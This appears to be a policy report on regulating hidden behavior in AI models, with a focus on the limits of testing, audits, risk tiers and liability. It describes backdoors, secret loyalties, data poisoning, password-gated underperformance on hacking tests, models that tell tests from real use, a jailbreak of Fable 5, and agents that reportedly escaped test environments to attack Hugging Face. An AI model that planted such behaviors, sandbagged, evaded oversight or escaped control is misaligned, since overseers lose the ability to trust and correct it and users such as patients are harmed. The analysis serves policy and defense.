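The tests cover visible behavior. On a test of 3,000 questions, a model could answer 300 wrongly and still pass, and a backdoor would lower its score only if a question happened to contain the trigger. A filing number therefore shows that a model usually answers known kinds of question as the government wishes. Screening the training data is more likely to catch planted behavior, but only if the screeners look for more than banned opinions.

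Some companies at first waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. Sheehan notes that Chinese models still largely caught up with American ones, and credits this mainly to talent, capital and computing power. Regulators had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies in 2022, but years of designing tests and reviewing results made enforcement faster and more reasonable. China's experience suggests that pre-release review need not cripple an industry, but nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without it.

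Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, draws the opposite lesson from China's registry. China designed it as a light requirement for services already in use, but registration turned into licensing when regulators began withholding approval until a model's politics satisfied them. Loesel expects any government that can block a developer's revenue to demand concessions, which could extend from guardrails against hacking to a model's opinions on federal policy. China shows that this can happen, but the risk is smaller where a statute lists the permitted grounds for refusal and developers can appeal to an independent court.

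### The US order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a much lighter system. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners." Some summaries instead count the 30 days back from public release, which may come later. The order also states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license.

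This review assesses how a model could help someone attack computers. A model could do badly on every hacking test and still have a secret loyalty, so passing the review would provide almost no evidence about hidden behavior.

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but was still keeping it private on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either of those terms. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials also asked companies to submit versions close to the ones they planned to release, which is sensible because a review of an early version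 provides little evidence about weights that change afterward.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use and Mythos 5 has fewer. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

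The order was about a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers, whose prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. CyberScoop likewise reports that the capabilities weren't cutting-edge, but that Amazon's findings convinced officials that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the problem.

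Anthropic's comparison matters because a ban prevents only the harm that people couldn't do with other models. If the comparison is right, the outputs in Amazon's report were weak grounds for withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. But it doesn't fully address the officials' fear, because a better jailbreak might have released far stronger abilities from the same model. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a broad jailbreak. A regulator who required immunity to jailbreaks would again be asking for proof of an absence, and Anthropic argues that no developer can currently make a model immune. It also argues that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

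The dispute could be resolved because people could demonstrate this flaw. Anthropic reproduced the technique and trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block it more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards. Commerce let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. If officials had instead suspected an undetectable backdoor, Anthropic would have had no flaw to reproduce or fix, and officials could not have used a test to decide when to lift the order.

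The government's procedure was poor even for a flaw that could be demonstrated. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials described the evidence only orally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export license. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) faults Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 without submitting it for the voluntary 30-day review. But the framework for that review wasn't due until August, and Anthropic says it had tested the safeguards with the US government for weeks before launch.

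The episode brought the United States close to licensing AI models, though no law established a licensing system. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the August framework "voluntary in name only" because a company that refuses to cooperate has to fear export controls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute with clear, public procedures.

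### Small developers and public weights

Licensing tends to favor large companies. A $2 million review would take 0.2% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $1 billion and 40% from one that earns $5 million. Secret rules add to the advantage. Only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the August framework, according to a source quoted by Fortune (2026), and smaller developers don't know the thresholds or who the "trusted partners" are. The framework would probably exempt many of them from review because their models are less advanced, but larger competitors may still gain from early access and from helping to shape the rules.

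Training records would be a particular problem for the hospital's supplier, which has none for its base model. If every applicant had to supply complete records, small suppliers would need to buy from the few developers that could provide them. Regulators could reduce this burden by examining each base model once and letting suppliers refer to the result. Similarly, the FDA lets an ingredient maker file confidential manufacturing details, which drug companies that use the ingredient can refer to without seeing.

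Models with public weights are harder to license, because the developer can't withdraw the copies. The August framework reportedly exempts them, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering including them. MacCarthy objects that the exemption makes safety review depend on a business decision. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during testing, yet Meta could avoid review of version 1.2 by publishing its weights. China may take a different course, as its Commerce Ministry was considering export controls on both closed and open models, according to a July 2026 Reuters report cited by FDD.

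Critics reply that users can strip the safeguards from an open model within minutes, and that a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that governments can still act against the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them, which would make a banned model much less convenient to use. The inconvenience would discourage ordinary businesses more than a determined attacker who had saved a copy.

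Hidden behavior differs somewhat from misuse because the user is the potential victim and so has a strong reason to obey a warning. If someone finds a backdoor in an open model, a regulator can tell hospitals to stop using it even though the weights remain online. Public weights also let independent researchers run white-box audits without the developer's permission. A license for use in hospitals can therefore cover both open and closed models, even if the government never licenses their release.

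## Rules that scale with risk

A risk-tiered regime imposes heavier duties where hidden behavior could do more harm, without asking developers to prove that a model has none. The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers poisoned data and poisoned models in high-risk systems, but those rules don't apply until December 2027. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish and follow safety procedures. In a White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to bring in outside auditors. Under all of these rules, an auditor could truthfully sign a statement about a developer's procedures, but not about the absence of hidden behavior.

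### What the tiers measure

If a regulator can't get its estimate of the chance of hidden behavior below 2%, the expected harm depends on how much damage the model could do. Suppose hidden behavior would cause 10 units of harm in a letter-writing tool, 5,000 in a hospital and 10 million on a power grid. At 2%, the expected harm is 0.2, 100 and 200,000 units. Any single set of duties would be far too strict for the letter-writing tool or far too lax for the power grid.

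Lawmakers can't observe the possible harm directly, so they set risk tiers by something easier to see, such as how people use the model. Tiers based on use miss hidden behavior that causes harm outside the declared purpose. For example, a tool for the seemingly harmless task of drafting letters could leak patient records if it can read a hospital's mailbox.

Tiers based on capability depend on tests, which can miss a model's hidden abilities. For example, someone could train a model to fail every hacking test unless the prompt contains a password. The model would then fall into a lower tier than it should.

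Computing power is harder to fake. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the three state laws start at 10<sup>26</sup>. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Yet a model this small can still have hidden behavior. Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty in one with only 1.5 billion weights.

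Supporters of computing thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant for dangers that require great ability, such as help with building weapons. They can add that a small model can do serious harm only if someone connects it to something important, which tiers based on use can cover. This is a good answer for narrow backdoors. A broad secret loyalty, where the model finds its own opportunities, probably requires a more capable model, which a computing threshold is more likely to cover. A law that used only one kind of tier would therefore miss hidden behavior that the other could cover. Any fixed threshold will also miss more as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation.

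A developer's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out start-ups, government laboratories that sell nothing, and anonymous uploaders. These are all at least as likely as a large company to plant a backdoor, although a large company's backdoor would usually reach more people.

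### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* contains the wording most relevant to hidden behavior. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or the "pre-trained components used in training."

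The last phrase fits the hospital's supplier, which built its product on a downloaded model. The article can also cover accidents. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that outputs can change in unintended ways with or without an adversary, and the duty to resist errors and inconsistencies applies regardless of intent. The article fits worst when the provider planted the backdoor itself, since a provider isn't an unauthorized third party. That provider would probably break other parts of the Act, such as the duty to document the system honestly, but Article 15 gives an examiner little reason to look for sabotage by the provider.

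Article 15 requires a result, but qualifiers such as "appropriate" and "as possible" make compliance a judgment about effort. Without them, the article would require proof that nobody can supply. A more useful rule would require providers to declare how often their checks catch a planted backdoor. The article requires them to declare a system's accuracy, but not this detection rate.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A system for a listed use that is already on the market by the December 2027 date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, though systems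 for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early. It could also discourage them from replacing a suspect base model, because the replacement might count as a substantial modification.

The Act separately regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, protect them from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. ComplexDiscovery points out that the omnibus didn't delay the date the EU's AI Office gained its full enforcement role, August 2, 2026.

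Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for them to assess four kinds of risk, generally with outside evaluators: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering and running background checks on staff who can access the model's weights. These measures address planted behavior more directly than anything in Article 55, the part of the Act they support. But the code does not specify what share of poisoned text the required data checks must catch.

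### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." They must explain in it how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes by insiders or outsiders.

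That last duty would cover an employee who secretly altered the weights. It might not cover an executive with the authority to order the change, and a stranger's poisoned web page doesn't alter any weights directly. SB 53 does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could break the law by making such statements to conceal a sufficiently dangerous backdoor.

Under the law, "catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. A backdoor that made a hospital's model underdose one patient at a time, with a doctor approving each dose, would normally fall outside the definition.

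New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and follows the same approach. It adds a registration requirement for large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. Law firms describe the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a check on whether the developer complied with the law and whether its internal compliance controls work. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations," which sounds more like a judgment about the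 model itself.

If Skadden is right, a developer whose framework never mentions backdoors could pass an audit without anyone looking for one. On the broader reading, an auditor would at least have to ask whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The industry group TechNet objected to the bill for this reason, saying private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations," according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

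Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that has to hire an auditor would have annual revenue of $500 million, and a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. The fine might cost the company less than a thorough audit, although the publicity could hurt it more than the fine.

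### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and report to an independent committee of its board.

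Monitoring alignment could include looking for secret loyalties, but the accord's examples are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems. A company could therefore keep its promise without searching for a backdoor. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House also announced no way to enforce the accord.

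The companies later agreed that each would form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, which is also the deadline for hiring auditors. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and Stan adds that the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. An auditor who starts work in December may therefore have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month, and will then be applying standards that the company chose.

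### What an auditor could sign

An auditor's statement can be true even if the model has a backdoor, as the last column of this table shows.

| Rules | What they mainly demand | What an auditor could truthfully sign |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A result, limited to what is appropriate | "The provider took these measures against poisoning, and they caught 60% of planted test cases." |
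| EU duties for models with systemic risk | A process | "The developer ran these evaluations, recorded the results and acted on them." |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Disclosure of a process, and following it | "The developer published its framework and followed it." (Neither law requires an audit.) |
| SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit | "The developer complied this year, apart from these exceptions." |
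| White House Accord | A voluntary process | "The monitoring and controls operated as intended during this period." |

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to screen every training dataset for poisoned documents. An auditor picks 60 datasets at random from the past year and finds a screening record for each. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% sure that the developer skipped screening for less than 5% of that year's datasets. But the auditor would still conclude that the control "operated as intended" even if the screener missed half of all poisoned documents.

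Such a statement still makes it less likely that the developer was careless, and an investigator can compare it with the records after an incident. It is much more informative if the auditor also tests the screener with planted poison, but none of these rules clearly requires that.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose someone uploads a model with 8 billion weights to a public repository under a false name, and nobody knows who trained it or on what data. A city office uses it to draft letters, a hospital uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency, and an electricity company uses it to help run the grid. The weights, and any backdoor in them, are the same in all three places.

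| Use | Main duties under the EU AI Act | Who bears them |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | In some cases, marking the text as AI-generated; nothing on poisoning | The supplier of the drafting tool |
| Sorting emergency patients | Article 15 and the other high-risk duties, from December 2027 | The supplier, or the hospital if it built or repurposed the tool |
| Helping to run the grid | The same, but only if the system is a "safety component" | The software supplier, or the electricity company if it built the system |

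The uploader also has duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even from outside the EU. But regulators can't fine an uploader if they can't locate them, and the Act exempts many open models below the systemic-risk threshold from most of the paperwork. In practice, the burden falls on whoever builds the model into a product.

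The hospital would become the legal provider of a high-risk system if its staff started using the city's letter-writing tool to sort patients. It would then need measures against a poisoned base model, but would have none of that model's training records. For most of the listed uses, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance, so no outsider would have to check those measures.

Since the hospital can't learn much about p, it should concentrate on limiting the harm. It could let a nurse set each patient's urgency first and allow the model only to raise it. A backdoor then couldn't mark a heart attack as minor. It could still delay one patient by moving many others up, so the hospital would also need to limit how many patients the model can move up in an hour. These limits would make the tool less useful for spotting patients who could safely wait.

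The grid is a harder legal case, although the possible harm is greatest there. The omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component." Orrick explains that the term now excludes systems used solely for purposes such as optimization and efficiency, but still includes those whose failure would endanger people's health and safety. Suppose the company uses the model only to forecast demand and save fuel. Engineers would ignore an obviously bad forecast and nobody would be hurt, but if a backdoor produced a plausible false one on the coldest evening of the year, homes could lose their heating.

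The forecasting system may therefore be high-risk only if "failure" includes sabotage. A regulator has good reason to include it, because Article 15 requires high-risk systems to guard against poisoning. A definition limited to accidental failures would exclude some of the systems that most need that protection. The company could also reduce the danger by keeping extra generators ready and running a simple forecast alongside the model, though both would use up some of the savings.

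In the United States, the same model would probably fall below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in all three states, and its anonymous maker hasn't signed the White House Accord. Neither the state laws nor the accord would put any duty on the city, the hospital or the electricity company as users. These users would have to rely on other regulators, such as the FDA for the hospital, and on their own caution.

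### When small harms add up

When regulators set risk tiers by use, they assess each use separately, but a backdoor can affect all of them at once. Suppose 200,000 offices draft letters with the same model, and on a certain date the model changes the bank account number in one invoice at each office. If each office loses €500, the total loss is €100 million, even though no office was using the model for anything classified as high-risk under the EU Act.

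One reply is to add a tier for widely used models. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, and one factor is whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But people can download open weights without registering, so this count could miss the anonymous model.

Another reply is to give low-risk users a few cheap duties. An office could keep a record of which weights it uses, so that a warning about them would reach it, and have a person check any payment details. These duties would cost far less than auditing every letter-writing tool, and they would help even if nobody had found the backdoor in advance.

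### Audits that turn into box-ticking

Auditors can complete every required step and learn very little. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its model had a backdoor.

Desai (2026) similarly complains in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord doesn't define who may conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

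The Illinois bill faced the same criticism while it was in committee, when a state senator said nothing in it would stop "my next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. Legislators then tightened the bill. The auditor must now have demonstrated competence, can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result, according to Skadden and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must hand over unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

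These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners proposed further conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and companies to admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Some of this has begun. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Such access could help with hidden behavior if it lets evaluators study the training process as well as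 the finished model.

An auditor can be independent and have access to a model but still be unable to find hidden behavior. A regulator could test this ability by giving each auditor 20 models with planted backdoors and 20 clean ones, without saying which are which. An auditor who found 12 of the 20 backdoors would have a measured detection rate of 60%, though with so few models the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The regulator could publish the results and drop auditors who do no better than chance. Auditors might prepare for the kinds of backdoor they expect, so the regulator would have to keep changing the kinds it plants.

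## Rules that wait for evidence of harm

An evidence-of-harm regime lets developers release models freely until harm, or specific evidence of it, appears. This stops governments from banning models over dangers that nobody has shown to exist, but it works poorly for hidden behavior. A backdoor may do nothing until it does serious damage, and the victims may never learn what hurt them. Governments can partly make up for this by requiring developers to report incidents and by committing in advance to act when specified evidence appears. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 may show how much a developer is legally expected to foresee.

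### The case for waiting

Anyone can suspect any model of a secret loyalty to any of a hundred governments or companies, and no test can clear it, so a regulator who acts on suspicion alone has no reason to stop anywhere. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of the view that regulation should wait for evidence, and mostly opposes that view. The investor Martin Casado, for example, wants to keep existing law until people understand AI's "marginal risk," the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom said something similar in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

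Early rules can also lock in mistakes. Suppose a regulator in 2023 had ordered developers to remove backdoors by adversarial training. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed a year later that such training can make backdoors harder to detect, but developers would have had to continue it until someone changed the rule. Such changes can take decades. Congress, for example, took 38 years to exempt pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause.

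Supporters of waiting add that liability already deters carelessness, because a developer who expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. They also argue that restrictions would delay AI's benefits. *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Politico the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI.

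Hidden behavior fairly clearly poses a marginal risk under Casado's test. Ordinary software can contain backdoors too, but a large model is much harder to inspect. The size of the risk depends on how often anyone plants a backdoor, which nobody knows.

### Harm that leaves little evidence

Waiting works best when the first accidents are small and people can see what caused them. Suppose a backdoor in the hospital's model raises the death rate among patients with a certain demographic marker from 2% to 2.5%. Investigators would need the records of about 5,000 such patients to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation. By then the backdoor would have caused about 25 deaths. They would still have to show that the model caused the increase, rather than a new drug or a change in staff.

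If a backdoor is triggered by a date, there may be no small accidents before a large one. A thousand hospitals could use the model safely for two years and then all receive wrong doses from it on the same morning. Casper and colleagues compare AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Two years of safe use provide no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor set to activate in the third year.

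An attacker who targets one patient leaves no statistical pattern either. A doctor approved the dose, so the death looks like an ordinary medical error. If the hospital has deleted its logs, nobody can rerun the model on the same record.

### The evidence dilemma

The problem is a severe case of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma." AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, published in February and written with guidance from more than 100 experts, takes no position on which policies to adopt. It notes, however, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

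An undetectable backdoor makes the dilemma worse, because people who wait may learn nothing until someone uses it.

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass some rules sooner. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but they list 15 process rules that would produce evidence, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025 they counted nine of the 15 as adopted in the European Union and one in the United States. Later that year Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53, which consists largely of process rules.

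They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Industries have exploited gaps in evidence before. S. J. Green, who once ran research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay."

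One paper that Casper and colleagues criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors, which asks for strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues say that five of the 17 had industry ties the paper didn't disclose. That is a reason to check the paper's arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

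Supporters of evidence-based policy agree with their critics that governments should encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more and monitor models in use. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do until the evidence arrives. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI researchers should build formal agreement, as climate scientists do through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel has produced six main reports in 37 years, and the hospital's regulator needs an answer much sooner.

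Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks of process rules when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible." Paperwork burdens small suppliers more, and a registered model may look safer than it is. For hidden behavior, registration is mainly useful for showing officials whom to warn after someone finds a backdoor, since it won't reveal the backdoor itself.

### Whether a laboratory demonstration counts

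Researchers have already planted backdoors and measured how well they work, so there is evidence about hidden behavior without waiting for a death. Bommasani counts theory, evaluations and simulations as rigorous evidence if the methods are sound and others can repeat them. By that definition, the undetectability proofs and the poisoning experiments are rigorous evidence of risk, though not of harm.

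Laboratory evidence bears on only part of the risk. The chance that a stranger has planted a backdoor in a model is the chance that someone tried, multiplied by the chance that the attempt worked. Suppose the regulator estimates a 3% chance that someone tried and a 50% chance that an attempt works. The chance of a backdoor is then 1.5%. With harm capped at 500, the expected harm is 7.5, less than the benefit of 10. If new experiments then show that such attempts work 90% of the time, the chance of a backdoor rises to 2.7% and the expected harm to 13.5. The regulator should now refuse the use or demand better safeguards, even though nobody has been hurt.

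The 3% figure depends on who has a motive and an opportunity, and on how often investigators catch someone trying, so the experiments can't show that it is right. But they do bear on it indirectly when they show that an attack is cheap. Linford's newsletter reported in late November 2026 that Claude agents had planted hidden backdoors in AI models for under $30, which almost anyone could afford.

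A laboratory demonstration should count as a reason for general precautions, such as dose limits or a new kind of audit. It is a poor reason to ban one company's model, because it applies equally to every other company's.

### Liability for a backdoor nobody could have found

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the supplier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. In the hospital example, dose limits and doctors' approval would prevent about 38 units of expected harm, and their burden would be 4 units even if they slowed the doctors down. A supplier who left them out would probably be negligent, even though nobody could have found the backdoor.

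The patient would find it harder to blame the supplier for skipping an audit, because the patient must show the audit would probably have prevented the harm. An audit that finds 60% of hidden behaviors probably would have prevented it, but one that finds 24% probably wouldn't have. No audit would have found an undetectable backdoor, so the supplier could admit to skipping every audit and still win on this point.

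A supplier would struggle to argue that a poisoning attack was unforeseeable, since researchers have published such attacks for years. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. The supplier might have a better argument if the harm came from unplanned behavior of a completely new sort. It could also blame the attacker's crime, but courts give this argument less weight when the precautions should have guarded against exactly that crime.

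Under strict liability, a supplier pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Plaintiffs are already suing AI companies on this basis. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims of strict product liability and negligence over design and warnings. Florida's June 2026 suit also includes both types of claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Treating a chatbot as a product is still unusual, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* suggests the case could set a precedent.

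Strict liability still requires a defect. A backdoor that a stranger planted fits the traditional idea of a manufacturing defect, because the product differs from what its maker intended. Unplanned behavior looks more like a design defect, and many American courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which brings back much of the argument about fault.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. Judges may presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely. But a supplier can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. In countries that have not opted out of this defense, it fits an undetectable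 backdoor almost perfectly.

A good argument for making the supplier pay anyway is that it chose the base model and earns money from it, while the patient could do nothing to avoid the risk. Strict liability also gives the supplier a reason to take precautions that a court might never think to require, such as switching to a base model with verified training. The supplier could try to recover the money from whoever made the base model, though not from an anonymous uploader.

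Strict liability deters suppliers only to the extent that victims can trace harm to the model. If the expected harm is 4.25 but victims can trace only a tenth of it, the supplier expects to pay about 0.43. Courts would have to award ten times the damage in the traced cases to restore the full incentive, and a small supplier would go bankrupt long before paying that.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

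In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The behavior was unplanned and did not come from a planted backdoor. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

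California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. It is seeking a court order to stop the harm, restitution and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents roughly 80 times. If a court counted each time as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000, though it might count many more.

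Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Part of the state's argument is that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A public-interest nonprofit had already sued on similar grounds, claiming that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

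The state also argues more broadly that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and still removed safeguards while testing them. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That last point may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it makes it harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

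If California wins because OpenAI ignored specific warnings, the ruling will be of little use in a case about a backdoor that gave no warning. If a court decides that knowing models are unpredictable is enough to make a developer liable, developers might have to guard against behavior that nobody has yet seen. The court could also avoid ruling on either argument by deciding the case on OpenAI's public statements alone.

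### Finding evidence sooner

Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and the state says it got mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A duty to report incidents would give officials the information they seek without a lawsuit.

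California's SB 53 sets reporting deadlines, but loss of control is reportable mainly when it causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. A better rule for hidden behavior would cover near misses, such as a trigger that a developer finds before anyone uses it.

Pooling reports can save lives. Suppose 100 hospitals use the model that raises the death rate from 2% to 2.5%, and each treats 500 patients with the marker every year. A hospital that studies only its own patients needs ten years to collect 5,000 records. If all 100 do this separately, the model causes about 2,500 extra deaths in that time. If they pool their records, they reach 5,000 in about five weeks, after about 25 extra deaths. Each hospital would have to record which weights it was using so that the right results could be combined.

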